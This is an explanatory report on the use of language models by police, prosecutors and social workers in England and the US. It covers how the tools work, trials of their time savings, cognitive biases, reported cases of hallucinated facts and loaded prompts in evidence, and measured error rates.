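# Safeguards for using language models in criminal and safeguarding investigations

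## What do investigators use language models for?

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes a likely continuation of whatever text a person gives it. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all run on such models. Police officers, prosecutors and social workers now use them to transcribe interviews, summarise phone data and case files, draft statements and suggest what to look into next. These uses appeal to investigators because they have far more recordings, messages and documents than they have time to review. However, a model can add details that are not in the evidence or leave out details that are, and an officer may trust the result without checking it or let it influence how they interpret everything they read afterwards.

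Forensic scientists have studied a related weakness in human examiners for about twenty years and have developed procedures to counter it. An examiner's judgment of a fingerprint can change with what they know about the case. How much those procedures help when the misleading account comes from a language model is a newer question, and the answer depends a good deal on how the model produces its account and where in an investigation people use it.

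### How a language model writes

A language model generates text by prediction. It splits text into whole words or parts of words, computes a probability for every piece that could come next, adds one of the likelier pieces to the end and repeats the process. *Landscape Study of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Criminal Justice System* (Smith, Shute and colleagues, 2025), written for American police and court managers, describes the process this way and attributes the probabilities to patterns in the training data. After this training, developers refine the model with worked examples and people's ratings of its answers.

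Suppose an officer gives a model the transcript of an interview with a woman who saw a man run off, and asks for a witness statement. Witness statements usually describe the man, so after "He was wearing a dark", the word "jacket" is a probable continuation whether or not she mentioned his clothes. The transcript usually outweighs this general pattern and the draft is right. When it does not, the draft includes a jacket she never mentioned, and nothing in the text distinguishes it from the accurate details. Engineers usually call this kind of fabricated detail a hallucination. Omissions are even harder to spot, because a reader has to know the source to notice that something is missing. In Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026), the computing lecturer Simon Thorne points out that asking the model to explain its answer is not a reliable check, because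 the explanation may be more generated text rather than a record of how the model produced the answer.

Developers often add a search step, called retrieval-augmented generation. The program first searches a chosen store of documents, such as the police codes of practice or one case file, and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. The model can then draw on material that was not in its training data, and the answer can list its sources. Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, accept that this makes fabrication less likely, but it remains possible. The search may miss the relevant passage, or the model may misstate a passage it was given. Citations make answers quicker to check, but somebody still has to look them up.

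Many police tools also run several programs in sequence. In RTI International's podcast episode *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), data scientist Anthony Berghammer describes the usual sequence for drafting a report from body-camera footage. One program turns speech into text, and others pick out objects, names, vehicles and places. A language model then writes the report, following background instructions that each vendor treats as a trade secret. If the first program transcribes a name wrongly, the language model receives the wrong name as if it were correct.

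### One case, from first report to court

Calder and colleagues list 15 tasks in the policing of England and Wales that language models could do within about five years. Many are already at trial or proof of concept. An invented case shows where these tasks could arise in an investigation. A woman rings the police on a Saturday night to say that her former partner has come to the house and hit her brother with a bottle while her six-year-old son watched from the door.

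Attending officers could ask about their powers of arrest or search using a policy aid, a chatbot that retrieves answers from police rules. This is the only listed task at the community policing stage.

Five tasks are part of intelligence work, which gathers information to start or support an investigation. An analyst could use a model to summarise earlier reports about the man, summarise a chart of calls to the address, and condense body-camera video by captioning the frames and ranking them by importance. The analyst could also use a model to search street footage for "man on a bicycle" and to black out the details of uninvolved people before passing material on.

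Eight of the uses are in the investigation stage. A model transcribes the woman's interview, translates the account of a neighbour who speaks little English, and suggests questions suited to the offence. It turns the interview transcript into a chronological statement on the standard witness form, the MG11. It extracts key words, finds passages in different statements that support one another, and lists the "points to prove" (the facts that the prosecution must establish for that offence) missing from a statement. It can also fill in a risk questionnaire, in this case the one for domestic abuse.

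The last task is drafting the police report, such as the MG5 form, that summarises the case for the charging decision. For a serious offence, a lawyer at the Crown Prosecution Service decides whether the evidence offers a realistic prospect of conviction and whether a prosecution is in the public interest. If the man pleads guilty, the MG5 forms the basis of the prosecution and no witness has to give evidence, so an error in the summary may not be tested further. If he pleads not guilty, the defence can compare the woman's testimony with her statement and use every discrepancy. Calder and colleagues draw 17 risks from this pattern, in which an early error can cause a weak case to go ahead or a strong one to fail months later.

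Language models can also brief an officer who is taking over a colleague's investigation. *Don't Let AI Do the Policing*, by Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, reports on a November 2025 workshop where police, officials and academics tried out four systems, including a chatbot for these handovers. One participant worried that a mistake in such a briefing would persist because the new officer has no memory of the case to check it against.

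Summaries, searches and proposed questions all produce leads, although suggesting leads is not listed separately among the 15 tasks. A lead is a suggested person, place or line of enquiry to follow up, and is not itself evidence. Longeye, an American start-up, sells software that searches jail phone calls, interviews and footage and flags conversations that may matter, such as a confession. Its chief executive, Guillaume Delepine, says in Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* that he tells agencies "don't bring the chatbot to court", but to use it to find the moment in the recording and bring the recording. In Cape May County, New Jersey, detectives used AI to look for clues in the decades-old disappearance of an 11-year-old boy, according to News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (2026).

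### The child at the door

The same call also starts a safeguarding investigation to find out whether a child, or an adult at risk, is being harmed and what would keep that person safe. Social services usually lead it, with help from police, schools and health staff. Under section 47 of the Children Act 1989, a council in England must make enquiries when it has reasonable cause to suspect that a child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. The Care Act 2014 sets a comparable duty for adults with care needs who cannot protect themselves.

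Detectives investigate a past event and need proof beyond reasonable doubt that a particular man committed a particular offence. The social worker assesses future risk, has to act on suspicion, and may have to decide within days whether the boy can stay at home. A dropped charge does not end the social worker's enquiry, and if the matter reaches a family court, the judge finds facts on the balance of probabilities. The social worker also relies on different evidence, such as years of case notes, remarks by teachers, and their own impressions of the state of a kitchen or a silence in conversation.

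Social workers have mainly adopted transcription tools because so much depends on their notes. Magic Notes, from the British company Beam, records a home visit or assessment on the worker's phone, writes a summary and suggests follow-up actions. The Guardian reported that by September 2024 seven English councils were using it and about two dozen others had piloted it or were doing so. AI use has gone further among probation officers, who supervise offenders in the community. *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, a June 2026 UK government announcement, describes AI tools for every probation officer in England and Wales.

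### Trials and routine use

The best count for the police comes from researchers at Northumbria University and their partners, who mapped 70 AI tools across criminal justice in England and Wales. In June 2026 they reported that 27 were live and about 34 were at trial or pilot stage. The tools include facial recognition and crime prediction, which do not need a language model. Statewatch's *England and Wales*, an article by a civil liberties monitoring group, adds that 40 per cent of the tools use generative AI, which creates new content, for at least one task. It counts 27 tools in trials and classes the rest as experiments or unknown uses. The headline figures do not show how many of the generative tools are live, so 27 live tools does not mean 27 language models in use on cases.

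The government wants that number to rise quickly. On 10 June 2026 it launched PoliceAI, a national centre with £75 million over three years to test AI tools and help forces adopt them. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026), up to ten forces will run large pilots in 2026–27 of tools that triage, summarise and help disclose digital evidence, and all forces should have them in 2027. The UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) also lists case file assistants, rapid analysis of CCTV, and pilots of transcription and translation. Chief officers still decide which tools their force uses.

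Some had gone ahead without waiting. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026) reported in June that police had paused the use of AI in court statements because of doubts about accuracy. Alex Murray, the centre's interim director, has said that forces need to slow down and assess systems properly before using them in criminal justice work. At the end of 2026, AI evidence summaries are being tested in large trials and the use of AI in court statements is paused. Chatbots such as Copilot are on many office computers, where it is harder to tell whether staff are testing them or using them routinely.

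American police have gone further in making AI-drafted reports part of their daily work. The leading product is Draft One, from Axon, which dominates the country's body-camera market and has contracts with 17,000 agencies. An officer enters the type of crime, its severity and whether there was an arrest, and the tool drafts a narrative from the camera's audio. The officer must then fill in gaps, correct errors that Axon inserts on purpose, and sign the report. News From The States found that officers in several New Jersey towns rely on AI for incident reports, while San Francisco was still piloting Draft One on citations and lesser cases when Axios reported on it in January 2026. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that police in Kennewick, Washington, have not switched on the AI features in their Axon contract because they have yet to decide whether AI may draft a report on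 an arrest or only on something like a theft.

### Time saved, claimed and measured

Ministers expect PoliceAI to free about six million hours of police time a year by 2028. Police Professional's *Government says PoliceAI could save 6 million officer hours a year* also reports the government's example of a kidnapping case in which AI went through 800 hours of footage in three hours. South Yorkshire Police built a prototype that summarises case files and flags inconsistencies between interviews, and estimate that with further development it could halve the time officers spend on case preparation. Axon advertises an 82 per cent cut in report-writing time, based on one Colorado department. It also told Proof News that Draft One had saved 2.2 million minutes over 100,000 reports, or 22 minutes per report.

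*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024, *Journal of Experimental Criminology*) describes a randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, that tested whether Draft One saves officers time. The researchers assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. The records system logged the time from when an officer opened each report template to when they submitted the report. Across 755 reports, there was no significant difference in time between the two groups.

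The null result is evidence against a large time saving, though the plain average is too noisy to show this. That average favours the AI group by 30 minutes with a standard error of 40, because a few reports took extremely long from opening to submission. The team's analysis on a logarithmic scale is much more informative because it keeps every report but reduces the influence of the extremes. In that analysis, the AI group was about 2 per cent faster, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 20 per cent faster to 20 per cent slower. Reports at this department had been taking 55 minutes on average, so a saving of ten minutes is only just compatible with the data, and Axon's figures of 22 minutes or 82 per cent are not. A comparison over a full year, with 6,084 reports, also found no significant difference.

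One likely reason is that the narrative is only part of a police report, and officers still had to enter every person and every item of property by hand. Barter, the Manchester lieutenant who worked on the study, also thinks they spent time verifying and correcting the drafts.

Later evidence is similar. Proof News mentions a comparable finding from Anchorage, and Adams said in the RTI International podcast in May 2026 that more and more agencies had seen the same result. The National Policing Institute, an American research body, counts two randomised studies that did not find the savings early adopters report. In England, *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) assessed a different tool, which drafted witness statements in a trial at Hertfordshire Constabulary. According to the evaluation, as quoted by Calder and colleagues,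 the tool makes more work for the force's disclosure officer and for the Crown Prosecution Service, because the force has to disclose every version of the transcript and statement that officers produce with it. The Manchester trial used a tool built on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. A better model may need less correcting, but it would not do the data entry unless someone redesigned that as well.

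Officers' impressions are a poor guide to whether drafting with AI saves time. About half of those who used Draft One in Manchester believed it had saved them time. Barter explains this by saying that drafting with AI takes less thought, so it feels faster.

None of these trials tests the strongest argument for the tools, which is that they can search material nobody would otherwise open. Delepine says about 70 per cent of investigators lack time to review all their digital evidence. He sells software to investigators, but the backlog is real. Calder and colleagues argue that a video search that misses some relevant frames may still be better than no search. It makes little sense to judge a drafting tool by that standard, because the officer could have written the report without it.

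### Four biases

The obvious way to save time with a language model is to check its output less. Thorne notes that verifying every significant claim against the evidence uses up part of the time the tool saved. The Northumbria researchers add that people may stop checking altogether as a tool approaches perfect accuracy, and so miss its rare errors. Psychologists have names for the ways judgement can go wrong at this point, and the case of the woman and the bottle can illustrate each.

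Automation bias is accepting a machine's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. A driver shows it by following the satnav down a road that looks wrong. A detective shows it by signing an MG5 (the police case summary) drafted by a language model, which says the former partner "admitted the assault", without opening the interview in which he admitted only to being at the house.

Anchoring means staying too close to the first estimate or account. For example, an AI summary gives the time of an attack as 10.15. Footage from a neighbour's doorbell camera later suggests 11.00, but the detective settles on 10.30.

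Confirmation bias means seeking, noticing and believing evidence that fits a theory one already holds. For example, a detective who is convinced that a victim's former partner is guilty might ask a chatbot for everything in the file that points to him. The chatbot returns a long list, as it would for almost anyone with enough material on file, and the detective never reads a neighbour's mention of a second man.

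Contextual bias occurs when case information that is irrelevant to a piece of evidence changes how someone judges it. For example, a fingerprint examiner might read in the case summary that a suspect has a previous conviction for violence, then match a smudged mark from a bottle to him even though the ridges alone would not support it.

Better accuracy helps with the first of these examples but does little for the last. In that case the summary correctly reported a real conviction, but the examiner should not have seen it before looking at the mark.

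## What has gone wrong in real cases?

### An invented football match

On 6 November 2025 Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without visiting supporters. The city council's safety advisory group, which advises on large public events, had told Villa not to give visiting supporters any tickets, and it based much of its view of the risk on information from West Midlands Police. Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, examined what the force had told the group and reported his preliminary views to the Home Secretary in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026).

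The panel decided on the ban on 16 October, after two spoken briefings from the police. After an outcry, the panel's chair asked the force to put its information in writing so that the panel could reconsider the ban on 24 October. In its report, the force wrote that Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but that match never took place.

One interviewee told Cooke that the match came from a Microsoft Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". Cooke does not give the wording of the search, so we can't tell whether it was an open question or was worded as if an earlier match had taken place. Anyone could have caught the mistake quickly by checking a fixture list. The force had a dedicated intelligence structure that should have validated the material, but some of the report never went through it, and the commander responsible for intelligence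 did not help prepare the report.

On 23 November the Sunday Times reported that Dutch police did not recognise parts of the force's account of a Maccabi match in Amsterdam the year before. MPs on the Home Affairs Committee then asked where the report's reference to the West Ham match had come from. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told them it came from a Google search and denied that the force had used AI, according to Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). In January he corrected this in a letter to the committee, reproduced in Birmingham Live's *West Midlands police chief's second apology to MPs in full*. He wrote that he had learned of Copilot's part in it only on the Friday before, while the force was preparing its response to the inspection. By his own account, he had not known the source of that part of the report for about eleven weeks.

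Guildford retired on 16 January, and his acting successor apologised for the force's failings (Morris, 2026). In August the police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026), announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a member of staff. It alleged that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and then did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. It had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

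The match that Copilot invented at most helped to keep the ban in place. The IOPC describes the 24 October report as having underpinned the decision, but the panel had chosen to exclude the fans eight days earlier, and the spoken briefings it heard before doing so did not mention the match. The match was one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed in the report, and the only one he traced to AI. The force also wrote that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers, when Dutch commanders told the inspectors they had deployed 1,200. It wrote that Maccabi fans threw members of the public into a river, but the Dutch police knew of only one person who went into a canal. He was a Maccabi fan, and a pro-Palestinian group was apparently responsible.

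Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had shaped both the force's recommendation and how strongly the force argued for it. A month later the Home Affairs Committee reached a similar view and added that some of the force's other claims had also begun as a Copilot query, according to LBC. *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* (Harris, 2026) reported that the committee relied on confidential evidence for this. If the committee is right, Copilot supplied some of the material, beyond a stray fixture, that made a one-sided account look well sourced.

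### Output steered by the prompt

In *R v Jerome Gibson*, the problem was an officer's request to a language model, which did roughly what the officer asked. Gibson had pleaded guilty to inflicting grievous bodily harm, threatening someone with a bladed article and two counts of criminal damage. Before sentencing, a victim in England can make a victim personal statement, which tells the court how the crime has affected them. The judge then categorises the offence by the harm done and the offender's culpability, and a higher category means a longer sentence.

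In *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (2026), the barristers Bridget Dolan and Chloe Hill describe how an officer used Copilot to write a victim personal statement. He uploaded the transcript of the victim's interview and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible", with a focus on the knife. He quoted the sentencing guideline, asked for a statement that would meet the higher harm category, and told Copilot that he wanted the highest sentence and a text that would "make a judge or reader weep". The resulting statement drew on the interview, and the prosecution put it before the sentencing judge. The Court of Appeal considered that it read very much like advocacy.

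The judge seems to have recognised what the statement was, and took only two facts from it: that Gibson had worn a balaclava and that the victim feared he meant to kill her. Gibson was sentenced to 44 months. He sought permission to appeal, partly on the ground that the Crown had relied on a statement prepared with AI. In September 2026 the Court of Appeal called the officer's use of AI "deplorable" but rejected this ground. The victim had mentioned the balaclava and her fear in her interview, so Copilot had not made them up, and the judge had disregarded the rest. The statement had therefore not added to the sentence.

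The court also said that the police should never produce a witness statement of any kind "in this way", and that nobody should rely on such a statement in a criminal case. The scope of this depends on what "in this way" means. Dolan and Hill think the court was objecting to the corruption of the evidence, and that AI was the means of corrupting it. They point out that officers have always written statements for witnesses, and that this is proper if the statement is the witness's own uninfluenced account and the witness has read and adopted it. On that reading, the judgment does not settle whether an officer may ask a model for a plain chronological draft of the same interview. Forces that want to keep their drafting tools will rely on this interpretation. Defence lawyers will presumably say that the difference between a neutral prompt and a loaded one is a matter of degree, and that the court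 will see the prompt only if somebody has kept it.

In Arizona, Gabriel Horcasitas received ten years for killing Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage shooting, after a hearing that included an AI-generated video of Pelkey addressing him and the judge. An appeal court found the video unreliable and ordered a new sentencing, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… you think?*. Gibson's sentence, by contrast, survived because his judge chose to ignore the AI-generated material. That protection is fragile, since a less obviously theatrical statement might have influenced the judge without anyone noticing.

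The case also shows the limits of checking a draft against its source. A supervisor who compared the Gibson statement with the transcript line by line could have confirmed the balaclava and the fear but missed the problems with selection, emphasis and tone. The officer's purpose was obvious from the prompt, but an officer who wrote the same statement by hand would have left no such record of his intentions.

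Something similar is alleged to have happened on a larger scale in Derbyshire. In June 2026 the county's police announced a criminal investigation into whether an officer had perverted the course of justice by using AI to create evidential material in a number of cases. The force had taken the officer off frontline duties and had not named them, according to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026). Beschizza's *British police officer accused of using AI to fabricate evidence* (2026) noted that the BBC believed it to be the first case of its kind in Britain.

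Irish Legal News' *England* reports allegations that the officer, a detective who had worked on several rape investigations, asked the software for statements with as much impact as possible and for material that would help secure a charge. One source said that he used "good-sounding words" to reach outcomes he believed were justified. By late August prosecutors were reviewing several rape convictions, according to Police Professional, but the Crown Prosecution Service has not disclosed how many. It has contacted defence teams and the courts in what it calls appropriate cases. No report up to August mentions a charge, and none of the allegations has been tested in court.

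If they turn out to be true, the harm is worse than in Gibson's case because it happens earlier in the process. A sentencing judge reads a victim's statement in open court, with the defence present and the defendant's guilt already settled. A charging lawyer reads the police file in private and uses it to decide whether there will be a trial, so no defence lawyer is there to object to loaded wording.

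A further Derbyshire inquiry became public in October. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reported that the IOPC is investigating a senior detective who allegedly used Copilot to formulate policy decisions, assess and manage risk, and justify decisions in criminal investigations. The detective also allegedly entered sensitive operational and personal information. Derbyshire had approved Copilot in May 2025 for tasks such as drafting reports and summarising, on condition that nobody entered such data. The force referred the matter to the IOPC on 23 June after an internal review. The detective has received a notice of gross misconduct, but the IOPC has made no finding. This is probably not the officer from the June announcement, although the only source that calls them separate people is an unsigned online summary, *Senior UK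 Police Detective Investigated for Using AI to Maintain Case Records*.

This allegation is more serious than one of loaded wording. Investigators in England record their main decisions in a case and the reasons for them, so that a reviewer or court can later see why, for instance, the police ruled out one suspect and pursued another. If a chatbot writes the reasons after the decision, the record describes reasoning that nobody did when making it.

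### A film in the background

The best-known American example caused no harm. Police in Heber City, Utah, were testing two AI report-writing tools, Axon's Draft One and its rival Code Four. On one call, the camera recorded a television showing Disney's *The Princess and the Frog*, and the resulting draft said the officer had turned into a frog. According to TechSpot, someone noticed the error before the report was submitted. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), a long blog essay, quotes Sergeant Rick Keel's comment to the local station FOX 13: "That's when we learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports." The department kept using AI and added more review.

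Copilot invented the football match, but the frog in the draft report came from recorded speech, spoken by a cartoon character on a television in the room. Unless something in the transcript marks a voice as coming from a television, a language model has no good way to separate it from the voices of the people present. Checking the draft against the transcript would not catch this error, because the two match. The officer has to remember the scene or go back to the footage. Had the television been showing a police drama, the draft might have included a threat or a gun, and a tired officer might have approved it.

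AI can also contaminate a witness's account before the police write anything down. In *R v FGD* (2026), another Court of Appeal case, a prosecution witness had used AI to generate questions challenging their own account, with suggested answers. The trial judge stayed (halted) the prosecution. According to Bond Solon's *Court of Appeal warns that AI use by witnesses*, the Court of Appeal overturned the stay but warned that preparing in this way can amount to witness coaching, which English law prohibits. Even an accurate transcript of such a witness would include any changes the rehearsal had made to their account.

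### Nobody looked it up

The Crown Prosecution Service has also cited invented material, including in a case against a child. Police arrested the boy in April 2024 over something he had allegedly done at the age of 11. The service decided to charge him in October 2025, and his solicitors asked it to reconsider in February 2026. On 21 April, a senior prosecutor decided to continue the case. Her written reasons referred three times to a Court of Appeal decision called *R v J*, which does not exist, at least under the reference she gave. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later.

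Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) describes how the error emerged. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) sent the written record to the defence on 7 October, thirteen days before the High Court hearing, and the boy's lawyers found that the cited case did not exist. The judges described the prosecutor's explanation as "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the mistake had not changed the outcome. The Guardian understands that the citation came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search, but the court made no such finding.

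The Chief Crown Prosecutor's review cannot have included looking up the authority on which the written reasons relied. This matters because organisations tend to point first to a second signature when asked how they control AI. Here a second, more senior lawyer reviewed the decision and could have checked the citation in moments, but it stood for more than five months, until the document reached an opponent with a reason to doubt it. In July, LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026) reported another failure at the service, whose lawyers had cited two fake cases in written submissions to the High Court.

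The prosecutor and the West Midlands staff member also both seem to have come across AI output while searching for something, and neither was using a tool built to summarise a case file. A person who types a question into a search box may not think of the answer as AI output, and Guildford's insistence that it had been a Google search suggests that an organisation can easily lose track of the difference too. Rules that cover only the AI products a force has bought would miss AI output that staff get through a search.

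### What case reports cannot show

These cases are a poor guide to how often things go wrong, and probably also to which mistakes are most common. A mistake gets into the public record only if someone notices it, and some mistakes are far easier to notice than others.

Fake citations are among the easiest AI errors to detect. Anyone with access to a law library can look up a citation, and the other side has every reason to do so. Finding a wrong word in a witness statement requires the recording, the time to listen to it, and some suspicion that checking is worthwhile. Beschizza mentions a public database with more than 1,350 instances of AI-fabricated material in court filings, while far fewer police cases are known. Because errors in witness statements are harder to find, these counts don't show that lawyers are worse than police officers at using AI.

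SmarterArticles makes the same point about the frog, calling it the safest error the technology can make because no sergeant would approve it. The essay contrasts it with a hypothetical draft that says a suspect reached "into" his waistband when he had reached "toward" it. That change could justify a search or a shooting, and it would look like any other line in a police report. The essay has no count of such errors, but it seems right that review by officers removes the ridiculous mistakes and leaves mostly believable ones.

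Court records reveal only some of the errors. *Поліцейський з Англії попросив ШІ написати показання так, щоб суддя заплакав* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 affected by undisclosed AI use. The bureau worked from published judgments, and most criminal cases end without one, so its count misses any errors in those cases. A defendant who pleads guilty on the strength of a police summary may never learn that the summary was wrong. Police in three Wyoming towns are testing AI for reports and evidence, and no state law specifically requires them to keep the original draft once an officer has edited it. Without that draft, it may be impossible to tell whether the officer or the software introduced a false detail.

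News coverage can also bias the picture in the other direction, making AI drafting look worse than the handwritten reports it replaces. An AI error about a frog makes news around the world, while an officer's ordinary slip of memory does not. Only a comparison of the two kinds of report could show whether AI drafting is worse. Where the tool has been named, the English cases involve general-purpose assistants and search tools, not the specialist summarising products that PoliceAI plans to give every force in 2027. Those products may make fewer mistakes, or different ones.

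The largest gap is that every case here involves something a document contained, rather than something a model left out. If the AI summary in the case of the woman and the bottle dropped the neighbour's remark about a second man, every sentence in it could still be true, and neither the detective nor the charging lawyer would have a reason to reopen the neighbour's statement.

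## How often do AI summaries and drafts get facts wrong?

There is no reliable figure for how often an AI summary of a police case adds, drops or alters a fact. Researchers have assessed the quality of drafts from two police tools, one in Hertfordshire and one made by Axon, but neither team checked every statement against the recordings and counted the errors. The nearest measurements come from studies of tools that answer questions about legal and other documents, in which 13 to 40 per cent of answers contained something false or unsupported. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

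These figures mainly cover what a model adds. An investigator also needs to know what it leaves out, whether it attributes one person's words to another, and whether it makes a hesitant witness sound sure.

### Four kinds of error

Suppose the police use a model to draft statements and a case summary for a woman whose brother was hit with a bottle. She said her former partner had a bottle in his hand, but the draft says he brought it with him. This invented detail could change the charge, because arriving with a weapon suggests he meant to cause serious harm, and in England and Wales wounding with intent is a much more serious offence than wounding without that intent.

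An omission can do as much damage. If the brother told officers that he swung first and the summary leaves this out, the prosecutor has no warning that self-defence will come up, and may charge a case with little prospect of conviction. Omissions can also help a guilty suspect. Calder and colleagues point out that if the draft leaves out the one remark that proves an element of the offence, the prosecutor may choose a lesser charge or none.

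Wrong attribution is a particular danger with recordings of several people shouting. In *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs*, a paper on Axon's drafting system, Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2025), a group of Axon engineers and academics, acknowledge that transcription software can assign part of one person's speech to someone else when people talk over one another. If the brother shouted "I'll kill you" and the transcript gives the words to the former partner, the prosecutor has what looks like evidence of the former partner's intent. Some systems then use a language model to tidy the transcript and its speaker labels, which can add errors if developers have not trained the model for that job.

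Changes in emphasis are harder to identify. A neighbour says, "I think it was him, but I only saw his back", and the summary says that the neighbour saw him leave. The summary has the right people and event but drops the doubt, so a prosecutor would think the identification much stronger than it is. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a paper on detecting errors in model output, lists dropped hedges among ten types of error in summaries of financial texts. Others include swapped people, lost negatives, wrong dates and separate statements merged into one. All ten involve claims that the source does not support, so a check for these errors alone would miss a summary that left out someone's admission.

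Calder and colleagues say that the police should still list a faulty draft as unused material after it is corrected, and the defence could use it to suggest that the witness first gave a different account.

### Hertfordshire's statement tool

The best evidence on a British police tool concerns ADA, the Anathem Digital Assistant, which Hertfordshire Constabulary trialled on video calls with victims of domestic abuse. ADA transcribes the call and produces a draft witness statement two or three minutes after the call ends. It also drafts a risk assessment and a handover summary. The officer edits the statement, and the victim reads and signs it.

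Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, of the Open University, evaluated the first version between December 2024 and March 2025, while the force had paused the project. They interviewed three officers who had used ADA, along with managers, support staff and the developer. They also compared 14 AI statements with eight that officers had written. The material came from closed cases and test transcripts.

The statistical tests measured the style of the statements, not whether they were true. The AI drafts had fewer than half as many grammatical errors (3.9 on average, against 8.8), but they were harder to read, and software that classifies writing labelled them academic prose six times as often. One draft used the word "insidious", which the victim had never said.

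To check the drafts' facts, the evaluators relied on the interviews and an error log. The log includes a draft that described a woman as "of average height and brown hair", although nobody had described her in the interview. Another gave a man a stocky build and "a known history of violence", neither of which the victim had mentioned. A third placed a threat at around 18:00, about two weeks earlier, although the witness had given no time. In a fourth case, a witness had seen two people outside an aunt's house, and the draft added that the area was quiet, the weather clear and the view unobstructed.

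These inventions are probably not random, because they are details that police statements usually contain, like the invented jacket in the earlier example. Under guidelines from the 1970s, English judges must tell juries to consider the light, the distance and any obstruction before they rely on a disputed identification. The clear weather and unobstructed view that ADA invented would have made the prosecution's case look better, and given a lawyer less reason to ask how well the witness could see.

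The first drafts also had cruder faults. The name of an Indian politician, Akhilesh Yadav, appeared in a transcript, and asterisks replaced swear words that a court would need to see. The developers corrected these faults quickly, although some corrections caused new errors. Invented details became easier to prevent as the trial went on. Officers said that omissions were common, and that in complicated cases ADA did not always pick up the facts needed to prove the offence. It also included every person the victim had mentioned, even a new partner who had nothing to do with the crime.

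The evaluators also print extracts from an officer's statement and an ADA statement based on the same interview. The officer wrote that a man had pinned the victim down with his hands around the victim's neck, that he "didn't squeeze" and that he let go after a few seconds. ADA wrote that he had assaulted the victim "by attempting to strangle me" and had stopped "of his own accord". Strangulation has been a separate offence in England and Wales since 2022, so the choice of verb could affect the charge. The officer dated the incident to 18 February 2024, while ADA gave only "a Sunday morning". Their accounts of an emergency call also differ. In one, the man knocks the phone out of the victim's hand, and in the other he takes it and disconnects the call. Without the interview, a reader cannot tell whether the officer's version or ADA's is right.

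Officers were somewhat reassured that the victim reads the statement before signing it. However, people's memories can absorb false details they encounter after an event, which psychologists call the misinformation effect. Milne, in *Should AI be helping police with their inquiries?*, describes it as among the most robust findings in the field. A victim who reads, wrongly, that the weather was clear may come to remember it that way and would then repeat it honestly in court.

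### Seventeen risks in four groups

ADA's invented woman is the first example in Calder and colleagues' catalogue of 17 risks. They group the risks by whether an observer could detect them in the tool's outputs, its inputs, how people test it, or how people build and maintain it.

| Group | Risks | An example of the effect on a case |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Omissions and additions; inaccuracy; out-of-date knowledge; unsuitable style; misread dialect or idiom; social bias; drafts that may count as unused material | Two officers' statements come out almost identical, and the defence suggests collusion |
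| Inputs | Prompt wording; malicious prompts; leaks of sensitive information | Nobody kept the prompts, and the court asks whose version of events the statement gives |
| Evaluation | No agreed correct answer; no agreed tests | Nobody recorded a meeting, and the participants dispute the AI summary of it |
| Systems engineering | Inconsistent performance; unrecorded versions and settings; a supplier that has closed; tools that feed one another; too few expert witnesses | An officer uses an online translator before the drafting tool, and nobody can trace where an error began |

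The catalogue does not show how often any of this happens. Calder and colleagues expect codes of practice to deal with most of the engineering risks, such as failing to record which version of a tool an officer used. They think omissions, inaccuracies and sensitivity to the prompt come with the technology, and will become less common but never disappear.

An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss some problems in AI output because most of the text may be correct. Safety filters may remove offensive language, although a suspect's exact words can be part of what the prosecution has to prove. A summary may also emphasise different things depending on the subject's gender, as researchers have found with care records.

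### What researchers have measured

*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) comes closest to questioning a case file, because the researchers asked about a fixed collection of documents. The study found hallucinations in 12 of 40 answers: four of ten from Gemini, six of 15 from ChatGPT and two of 15 from NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites the passages it uses. The sample is small. If the answers were independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate of about 18 to 45 per cent, and the gap between NotebookLM and the other two could be due to chance.

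The errors also came in clusters. Gemini answers with at least one hallucination contained four on average. Suppose a tool gets 99 per cent of statements right and writes case summaries of 100 statements each. If the errors fall independently, about 63 per cent of summaries will contain at least one. If they cluster, fewer summaries will contain errors, but those that do will have several each. Either way, an officer who checks a few statements and finds them correct has some evidence that the rest are correct, but can't be sure that they are.

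The transcript of a deposition, which is a witness's sworn testimony taken outside court, resembles that of a police interview. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats hallucination as inherent and describes a way to bring omissions and unsupported claims to a reader's attention. It cites a study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools from companies such as LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters produced invented content more than 17 per cent of the time, even though they retrieved real documents before answering.

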